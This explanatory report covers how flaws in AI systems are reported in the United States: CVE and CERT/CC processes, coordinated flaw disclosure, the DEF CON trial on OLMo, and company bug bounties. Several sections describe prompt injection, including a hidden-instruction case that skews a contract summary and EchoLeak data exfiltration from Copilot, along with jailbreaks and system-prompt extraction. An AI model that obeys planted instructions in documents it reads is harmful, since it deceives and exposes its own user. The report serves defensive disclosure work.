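# Vulnerability disclosure for AI systems in the United States: coordinated reporting, information-sharing bodies and federal reporting duties

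## What counts as a flaw in an AI system, and how are software flaws reported?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security weakness to the right people so they can fix it before someone exploits it. The practice developed around ordinary software over about thirty years, and people who find flaws in AI systems now mostly have to use the channels built for software security. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, coordinates the repair and announcement of these weaknesses. The House version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress passes each year, would have the Pentagon run a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

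One reportable flaw in AI systems is what security researchers call prompt injection. For example, an office worker might ask an AI assistant to summarize a supplier's proposal in which the supplier has hidden instructions, in white type on a white page, to describe the offer as the cheapest available and leave out the cancellation fee. The worker can't see the instructions, but the assistant processes all the text in the file and follows them, so the summary praises the price and omits the fee.

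*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for reporting problems in AI systems and defines four terms that might apply to what the worker found. The broadest term, *flaw*, means a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. The worker's case is a flaw because the policy can be implicit. The developer may never have written down that the assistant should take orders from its user and not from a stranger's document, but anyone who uses the product assumes as much.

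The list of definitions gives *hazard* and *vulnerability* the same meaning, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. The form distinguishes them by whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The flaw in the hidden-line example is a vulnerability because the supplier used it, but a weakness that someone could exploit counts as one even if nobody has. "Hazard" suits cases where nobody intends harm. For example, a software manual containing the sentence "delete the old files first" could lead an assistant with access to the user's disk to delete files, though the manual's author meant no harm.

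An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. If a researcher had typed the hidden line into a test file, there would be a vulnerability but no incident. If the worker signs the contract and later pays the fee, the loss is clearly an incident. The case is harder to classify if the worker spots the trick in time. The assistant may already have violated the developer's policy by following the hidden line, which would make it an incident under the definition. But the worker would probably answer no to the form's question about whether the flaw has caused harm, for example to people, rights, property or infrastructure.

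Security bodies mostly work with narrower terms. The programme that catalogues software vulnerabilities looks for an exploitable weakness that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). The hidden line meets that definition if it makes the assistant leak the worker's email, and arguably if it only corrupts the summary. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one group does not, because nobody has broken into anything, though few people would deny that the model has a flaw. The paper itself defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Applying that definition depends on what the developer chose to document, which an outsider often cannot see, so the policy-based definition is easier for outsiders to use.

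### From discovery to publication

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and the public is told after a fix or an agreed time. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the work of handling a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. An example of such a flaw is a bug from autumn 2026 in OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenSSH on certain systems, in practice mostly Alpine Linux, accepted any long enough password for accounts that should not have accepted passwords at all.

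**Discovery and private report.** The OpenSSH team credited Özgün Kültekin with reporting the bug. A finder usually writes privately to the vendor, a term that covers anyone who makes or maintains the product, whether or not they are paid. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from CISA and its partners in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, advises vendors to publish a contact address in a standard file on their websites, to answer within a set time such as two or three business days, and to keep these reports away from customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally leak them. A good report includes a summary, an impact assessment and a proof of concept, which is the smallest demonstration that the weakness is real.

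A finder who publishes a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers, and most finders would rather not do that. Finders who wait also get public credit and a say in the publication date, while the vendor gets free information about its product and time to act on it. Either side can still harm the other, the finder by publishing early and the vendor by calling its lawyers. CISA has complained that some organisations meet unsolicited reports with fear and doubt, which drives finders away. CERT/CC advises everyone to presume good intentions and to prefer rewarding good behaviour to punishing bad.

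Sometimes the vendor doesn't reply, or the same weakness affects products from many companies. A coordinator can then pass the report between the finder and all the affected vendors. CERT/CC does this, and so does CISA, which accepts reports, including anonymous ones, through a platform hosted by Carnegie Mellon. Both sides have some reason to trust a coordinator, because it has no product to defend and exists to get the flaw fixed. It can also put pressure on vendors by publishing the flaw. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows the agency to publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact a vendor, whether or not a fix exists, if the vendor doesn't respond or refuses a reasonable timetable.

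**Validation.** The vendor or coordinator tries to reproduce the problem. Many reports go no further because they lack detail or describe something the vendor already knows. The vendor ranks the rest by risk because development teams can't address every report immediately.

**The CVE identifier.** A confirmed vulnerability gets an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability a unique identifier. The OpenSSH bug is CVE-2026-123158. Organisations called numbering authorities have permission to assign identifiers within a given scope, and many vendors are authorities for their own products. Bodies called roots supervise the numbering authorities. The top-level roots are CISA, the non-profit MITRE and, since December 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE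 As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*.

The CVE programme holds together because vendors, hospitals and makers of scanning tools all need a common name for the same bug. A vendor that assigns its own numbers also gets to write the record. The programme is slower and more fragile than it looks from outside. Some vulnerabilities receive an identifier almost at once and others wait weeks or months, according to the head of technology at one numbering authority, quoted in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). MITRE runs the programme on federal money, which nearly ran out in April 2025 before CISA found additional funds at the last moment, The Record reported.

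The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on its likely technical impact and how easy it is to exploit. A full record includes this score, the underlying type of weakness and a list of affected products, so that organisations can check whether they own any of them. For years NIST, the US standards agency, tried to add all of this to every CVE entry in its National Vulnerability Database. After submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced in April that it would fill in only entries that met certain priority criteria. It also will not routinely add its own severity score where the numbering authority has already supplied one. That authority is often the vendor, so the score customers see may now be the vendor's own rating of a flaw in its product. Anyone can email NIST to ask for a separate score.

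A high score does not mean that attackers are using a bug, so CISA keeps a separate list of known exploited vulnerabilities. When it added the OpenSSH bug on 9 November, it gave federal agencies three days to patch.

The vendor writes a patch or, failing that, finds a change of settings that blocks the attack. CISA and its partners suggest that the vendor check the product for similar bugs and let the finder test the fix. Everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret until publication. People argue most about how long this period, called the embargo, should last. Complicated bugs and bugs that involve many vendors need more time, but each additional party could leak the information, and someone else could find the flaw before the embargo ends.

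The second danger has grown. Hackaday reports that the OpenSSH team has seen a number of cases in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher then found it independently. The team has decided to release fixes more often instead of in batches. Hostile researchers are presumably finding the same bugs too, which weakens the case for long embargoes.

**Publication.** The vendor releases the fix with an advisory that states which versions are affected and what to do, and the CVE record becomes public at the same time. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where organisations exchange news of threats, may spread the warning further. A machine stays vulnerable until its operator installs the fix, and attackers can study the fix to locate the flaw. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm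 VulnCheck published 14 vulnerabilities in a controller for supermarket refrigeration and recorded the first attempt to exploit one of them 1 hour 40 minutes after they appeared in the National Vulnerability Database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for that device in March.

### Disclosure programmes and bug bounties

Reporting goes more smoothly if the vendor has already published a disclosure policy. The policy tells outsiders where to send a report, which tests it permits on which systems, and what reply to expect. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires civilian federal agencies to have one. Companies can usually decide whether to have one, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires it of suppliers that operate in the EU. CISA and its partners also want the policy to include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow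 the rules in good faith.

A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws. Payment attracts more people and more effort, but also people who are mainly after the money. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, closed its bounty in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were swamping his team. Curl still accepts reports of flaws, and a company without a bounty may do the same. A bounty also does not guarantee that researchers can disclose what they find, since some schemes bind them to secrecy through non-disclosure agreements. CISA and its partners treat payment as optional and warn vendors to check that an outside bounty programme does not forbid coordinated disclosure in this way.

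### AI models, the software around them, and software that AI searches

"AI vulnerability" can mean three different things, and news reports slide between them.

The first is a flaw in an AI model, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document. This kind of flaw can exist even when the code has no errors. The developer may have to retrain the model, filter its inputs, or accept that it will sometimes fail.

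Flaws also occur in the software around a model, such as the libraries that train it, the server that runs it and the program that connects it to a mailbox. These are ordinary bugs that can be patched, and the CVE system handles them much as it handles bugs in OpenSSH. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, counted 330 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up from 168 in 2024, by searching for the names of tools such as PyTorch and LangChain. The group admits that "AI vulnerability" is hard to define, and its search terms also included "prompt injection", so the total includes some model behaviour as well as software bugs. Such mixing is hard to avoid because one attack can depend on both. In the case of the supplier's proposal, the model follows the hidden line, but the software around it determines whether that can do anything worse than spoil a summary. If the program lets the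 assistant send email without asking, the developer can reduce the danger by removing that permission, without changing the model.

The third meaning covers flaws that AI has found in other software. The product at fault may be a browser or a refrigerator controller with no AI in it. The product's maker validates the report and ships the patch, and the developer of the AI model has nothing to repair. Most of the alarming numbers of 2026 concern flaws of this kind. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new CVEs by November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found that high- and critical-severity CVEs rose to more than 3.5 times their earlier monthly record after April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own.

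It is uncertain how much of this growth is due to AI. VulnCheck's head of coordinated disclosure attributes most of it to AI research. But the firm could count only 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) adds that people may also be looking harder for flaws. The small count probably reflects gaps in the records more than AI's actual contribution. Google's threat researchers explain in IT Pro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that public data has no standard way to mark a discovery as AI's, and that large cloud companies routinely fix the flaws AI finds in their own services without requesting a CVE identifier.

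## Why does the process built for software fit AI models badly?

Coordinated disclosure works well for a bug like the one in OpenSSH partly because the bug appears whenever the conditions are right, the maintainers can list the affected versions, and a patch removes the bug from every machine that installs it. One team also looks after the code, and nobody disputes that an unwanted login is a security problem. A flaw in an AI model can differ in all five respects. Ordinary software bugs sometimes differ in one or two, since some depend on timing and others are in libraries used in thousands of products, so the difference is one of degree.

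### Reproducing a flaw

A language model produces text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. The hidden line in the supplier's proposal might work on the assistant in only one run in fifty. A vendor who tries the finder's proof of concept ten times would then have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may well close the report.

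Checking a fix is even harder. Suppose the developer changes something, runs the attack 50 times, and it fails every time. If the attack originally worked 2% of the time and the change did nothing, the chance of 50 failures in a row would still be 0.98^50, or about 36%.

The 50 trials do give an upper limit on the true rate. If the attack works with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For small p this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 50 trials the bound is 3/50, or 6%, which is three times the rate the developer started with. It takes about 150 clean trials to show that the rate is now below 2%. Even then the true rate may be 1%, and an attacker who sent the file to 10,000 offices would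 succeed against about 100 assistants. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real attacks, and repeating one sentence 150 times is poor evidence of how often a reworded version would work.

Users also expect models to make mistakes, so a single bad output may not count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the vendor should update the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Some outputs, however, are so bad that one is enough to count as a flaw. For cases in between, the finder has to show a pattern, and either side can get the statistics wrong. A finder may submit only the failures, and a vendor may reject a sound report by claiming that the system is within its normal error rate,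 which outsiders usually cannot check.

### Versions and patches

An OpenSSH advisory can list the versions that administrators need to replace. Most people reach a commercial AI model through a website or a programming interface, and they often can't see when the company changes the model behind it. If an attack stops working, the person who reported it doesn't know whether the company fixed the flaw, an unrelated update hid it, or the last ten tries failed by chance.

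The developer may not be able to remove the flaw either. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines in ordinary code and rewrite them, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and there is normally no single faulty weight to correct. The developer can retrain the model on examples of the right behaviour, which makes the wrong behaviour less likely on similar inputs, or add a filter that blocks the prompts or answers it recognises. With either method, a differently worded prompt may still produce the behaviour, and the next round of training may bring it back. Cattell and colleagues therefore want vendors to keep the evidence from each accepted report and periodically retest later versions against it.

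*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of efforts to find models' weaknesses by attacking them, found that most of the vulnerabilities researchers had reported to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had persisted. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after first telling the company.

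Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. They can release a corrected version later, but they can't recall the copies people already have or the modified models built from them. Waiting for a fix before publishing a flaw therefore protects the users of those copies and modified models much less.

### Whose flaw is it, and is it a security flaw?

Several companies may be responsible for parts of the assistant that reads the supplier's proposal. One trained the model, another sells the assistant, and a third may have written the connection to the worker's mailbox. The model's developer may also supply it for dozens of other products that have the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across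 AI Platforms* that people often report an AI flaw to a single vendor without checking whether other vendors share it. A transferable flaw, which also affects models from other developers, is even harder to assign to one company.

Many harmful flaws involve no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points to two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing precedents that chatbots had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. It isn't obvious how a disclosure programme should handle such a case. The invented precedents might fall within the model's known error rate, or they might reveal a deeper problem that the developer should fix or at least warn about.

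Bias is even harder to deal with, because people disagree about what the right output would be. Cattell and colleagues use Facebook's moderation system as an example. An outsider who sees that it removed a post can't easily tell whether the system broke Facebook's long, complicated rules or made an understandable mistake. People lose trust in a working system if the company accepts an invalid report, and the problem remains if it rejects a valid one.

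### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Companies had already tried paying outsiders to find bias. In 2021, for example, Twitter ran a bounty on the algorithm that cropped its users' pictures. Cattell and colleagues turned the idea into a general process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. Much of the later work on reporting non-security flaws builds on their proposal.

Under their process, reports are judged against an extended *model card* for the particular system, whereas the CVE programme uses one definition of vulnerability for everything. A model card is a description that developers publish alongside a model. The extended card has to state the system's intent, meaning what the system is for and how well it should perform, preferably in numbers. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise a false positive rate of 0.001 for any customer with more than 100 machines. The card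 also has to state the scope, including known problems that the vendor doesn't expect to solve within a year.

A finder submits sample inputs, the outputs the system should not have produced, and an argument that they violate the card. The vendor first checks that the samples support the argument, then decides whether the behaviour falls outside the intent and within the scope. It can reject the report, including on statistical grounds, or ask for more data. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential vendor data that the finder never sees. An accepted flaw would get an entry in a public list modelled on CVE.

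The panel is meant to stop vendors from being the only judges of their own products. Cattell and colleagues expect it to have little work, since finders and vendors settle most software reports between themselves. That may be optimistic for reports about bias or political speech, where the two sides may disagree on what a fair sample is.

The bigger weakness is that vendors write the model cards. If a company promises little in its card, few problems count as flaws, and Cattell and colleagues note that some models come with very sparse cards. To address this, they propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people use the model that way, whether or not the vendor intended it. They don't specify how many users are enough, and the clause would apply only if the vendor agreed to it.

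### The trial at DEF CON

The organisers tested the idea over two days in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that filters harmful prompts and answers. They gave the system a model card with claims it could not meet, such as support for all common uses of a language model, so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

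McGregor and colleagues report that 495 people took part and submitted 200 flaw reports. Most worked through a web interface that recorded every prompt and answer, so they couldn't hide the runs where the model behaved well. The judges asked whether the problem was important, whether the data supported the claim, and whether the behaviour contradicted the model card. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The paper doesn't give the number of reports they accepted.

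The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but the vendor's side made the decisions. The event was therefore a much better test of the model card and the standard of evidence than of independent judging, which is arguably the most important part of the proposal.

The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had found only one example of a well-known kind of failure. Security researchers treat one working exploit as proof, but the judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. During the first day they introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards by disguising what the user wants, and claim $50 for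 each, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the $50 prize for them.

One security engineer was annoyed first by the demand for more than single prompts and later by the change in the rules. After several conversations with the judges, he produced two systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350 in total, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. The small prize kept people going but also filled the queue, and McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping a version of it with tighter limits.

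The judges also learned that when WildGuard flagged a prompt, the software sent it to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking it. OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier than the judges had expected. Participants had no way of seeing this. Most of the reports concerned the filtering of harmful content, so many of them partly reflected how the software connected the two models, which a model card for OLMo alone would not have shown.

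A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The judges then changed the model card to say that the model was not for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues believe this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, because the model still gives the advice and few users read model cards. Under the common-use clause, a vendor couldn't exclude a popular use just by changing the card.

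Other problems came from haste and from the subject itself. The organisers had three months and combined four separate pieces of software. Participants could label an answer as safe or unsafe only by writing about it in the report. Some reports made claims that their own data contradicted. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the country. The judges could consult lawyers and other specialists nearby, and they doubt that the event would have worked if they hadn't been able to talk to participants in person. A company that takes reports online from millions of users will have neither advantage.

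### Can existing CVE practice stretch to AI?

There is a case for fitting AI flaws into the existing system. In a thought experiment, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, by Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), several of them at CERT/CC, considers what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. CERT/CC already defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, so a flaw can qualify without an error in the code. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw in almost the same way, but adds safety and other harms. Spring and colleagues could answer only some of the questions they raised, however, and thought that others might need a new approach to managing vulnerabilities. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, argues for the existing policies on more practical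 grounds. Many organisations that adopt AI don't know it can be attacked, and applying familiar disclosure rules would help them notice.

Some flaws involving AI models already have CVEs. The first for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, CVE-2019-20634, concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. Attackers could use the filter's scores to build a copy of the model. GitLab, which hosts software projects, has a CVE for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private discussion. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, lists affected and repaired versions as it would for any other bug. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* describes another flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Instructions hidden in material the assistant processed could make it send out private data without the user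 clicking anything. This is much like the supplier's proposal, except that data escapes. Here too, the vendor can restrict the product without changing the model.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts proposed CVEs for models into faults in the surrounding software, tampering with weights or training data, and statistical behaviour such as bias or memorised data. It would give CVEs to faults in the surrounding software and handle tampering through supply-chain security, with a possible exception for models deliberately trained to misbehave. It treats statistical behaviour as a property of models that application designers must allow for. NVIDIA publishes models, so it benefits from a rule that keeps them out of the CVE catalogue. Still, the argument fits the CVE definition, and customers who have to act on a CVE usually need to know which product to update.

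The CVE programme leans the same way but has been slow to settle the question. Its AI working group grew out of informal meetings in 2024. In October 2025 the group showed the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers. The draft covers prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, seldom in the models themselves. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, gives a second-hand account of the group's earlier thinking. It reports that tricking a detection model generally doesn't qualify for an identifier, but prompt injection can if it causes a conventional weakness. That would fit a 2019 case in which researchers fooled the Cylance malware detector and got a public vulnerability note from CERT/CC but no CVE.

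Much depends on who receives the report, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* let each numbering authority, often the vendor itself, describe which vulnerabilities it covers. In July 2026 McIlvenny said that CERT/CC can also issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for AI flaws, after its experts have reviewed a report and decided that it warrants action. Its definition of a vulnerability still refers to security policy, so a hiring model whose only flaw is bias would probably not qualify. What counts as an AI-related CVE is also unsettled. Black Kite counted 2,130 for 2025, while Cisco Talos counted 330.

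The programme has also had a more urgent problem, which is the flood of ordinary software flaws that AI tools are finding. More than 700 people registered for a forum it held on the subject in July (CVE Program, 2026).

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, with its own identifiers, details of the affected model, and severity scores designed for AI. Its records could include an attack's success rate, which CVSS has no field for. But security teams and their scanning tools already look up vulnerabilities by CVE number, and a second database would help them only if vendors agreed to use it.

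## Where can a person report a flaw in a deployed model, and what happens next?

A person who finds a flaw in a commercial model can report it to the company that runs it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pay for some reports, but each has several reporting channels, and the finder has to work out which one to use. Reports of flaws in the website or the code around the model go to a security bounty programme. Reports of harmful or false output usually go to an email address or a feedback form and are unpaid. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, through programmes that researchers have to apply to join.

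### What the companies accept and pay for

Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes for many companies. In the rules it posted there in May 2026, Anthropic limits the bounty to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It asks people to email jailbreaks and other safety problems to a separate address, and does not mention payment for them in the rules. Anyone reporting a vulnerability must supply a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical.

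Some behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is also out of scope. In one mode the agent edits files without asking, and Anthropic considers the user responsible if other software on the machine then runs those files. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic was reworking this check in May. The company still accepted reports of ways to bypass the check, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates, which earn no payment.

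Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak has to get past Anthropic's safety filters and extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted researchers get free access to a test version of the model and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

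OpenAI runs its security bounty on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. An older version of the rules offered $200 to $6,500 for most vulnerabilities and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and OpenAI has since raised the maximum. In that version, OpenAI excluded model safety problems because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and directed people to a feedback form instead.

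In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Much of it concerns agents, AI products that act for the user, for example by browsing the web. A finder can report text that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans and of outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning. Jailbreaks are still out of scope. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy.

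The 50% rule would exclude some serious attacks. A hidden line that leaks files in one run in fifty can still do a lot of damage if the attacker sends it to enough offices. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high for this reason. It also quotes a softer version of the rule from the programme's terms, under which OpenAI accepts unreliable attacks with a high impact if the finder can show that the result was not a fluke. A finder who reads only the announcement might not report such an attack.

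OpenAI runs short private campaigns for jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. People had three weeks to apply.

Google moved its AI rewards into a dedicated programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask users to report harmful content through each product's feedback button, because it records the model version and context that Google's staff need to diagnose the behaviour. That is a good reason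 to use the button, since model flaws are hard to reproduce, but it doesn't explain why a useful report should go unpaid.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for not paying for jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who types it, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fixing them all may be impossible.

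The argument about sessions is weak when the output could help someone make a weapon, since the victims would be other people. The other two arguments are stronger, as the judges at DEF CON found when participants mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid much of the difficulty by setting a list of questions in advance and paying only for techniques that work on all or most of them. This test is clear, but it covers a small part of what can go wrong with a model.

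The companies also differ on secrecy. In its public bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to tell nobody about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. Its rules set no deadline for that confirmation, though researchers may report similar vulnerabilities to other companies. OpenAI's older rules also required secrecy until its security team gave permission, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. Google doesn't try to control what people disclose, but it asks for reasonable notice and withholds the reward from anyone who publishes before it has had time to fix the problem.

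### Coordinators and public databases

A finder can also go to a body that takes reports about any company's system. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting forms, four from AI developers and eight from such bodies. They recorded what each form accepts and what happens to a report afterwards, and compared the questions field by field. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

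The list includes CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and 0DIN (Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI). The other four entries are public collections: the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies, and the OECD's AI incident monitor.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Coordinates with others |
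|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI rewards) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
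| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, previously reported incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

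Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The count of three may be inaccurate. Longpre and colleagues looked at CISA's form for security incidents, but CISA takes vulnerability reports through a different platform, where people can stay anonymous. Anthropic's entry may also be out of date, because the survey cites an older disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed. Anthropic now sends everyone to its public bounty, where participants have to test from accounts tied to their HackerOne address but don't have to use their real names.

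The best channel depends on what the finder wants. A database can record a failure publicly, but the developer still has to fix it. CERT/CC can press vendors for a fix, but it handles only vulnerabilities. AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor also cover cases like the biased hiring model.

### Why people struggle to use these channels

Longpre and colleagues found five problems with the current forms. To solve them, they built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send one report to several recipients. This gives them some reason to stress the problems, but most of the evidence is in public forms that anyone can check.

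Many AI researchers didn't know that the reporting channels existed, or which one to use for the flaw they had found. They were often unaware of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and knew less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts do. A developer may have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

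It is also hard to tell what a programme covers. Google's rules on prompt attacks are a good example. In the version from March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* divided these attacks into four categories and accepted three:

- hidden instructions that change something in the victim's account or property
- instructions planted in a tool whose response is used for decisions that directly affect the victim
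- extraction of the model's initial instructions, if they contain sensitive information

The excluded category was making the product generate forbidden, misleading or false content in the user's own session. The attack through the supplier's proposal could be in or out of scope. The worker relies on the summary to decide whether to sign a contract, which suggests that the attack is in scope. But it changes nothing in the worker's account and only produces misleading text. A finder who tests it on their own account, as Google requires, will also see it happen in their own session.

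Two Google employees said that the scope of the company's AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google launched a new programme in October 2025 to clarify it, but SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were out of scope, while TechRadar listed them as covered. Both are probably partly right. Google pays for reports of prompt injections that affect a victim, such as by changing data, but not for reports of bad content alone. Ordinary users are likely to find these rules confusing too, since two technology news sites described them in opposite ways.

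Reporting channels overlap at other companies too. At OpenAI, more than one channel may cover the same kind of flaw. The databases sort harms into different categories, and a report written for one form can't easily be reused for another.

The forms also vary widely in length. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields and MITRE ATLAS's has 53. Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail. Even a long form may leave out the details that matter most. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers need to know which of these the finder used, and where the finder was, since local law may matter. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest.

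Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish flaw reports or share them with competitors, even when other models could plausibly have the same weakness. The coordination column therefore shows whether a channel provides for coordination, not how often it happens. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because that makes it urgent. Only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms.

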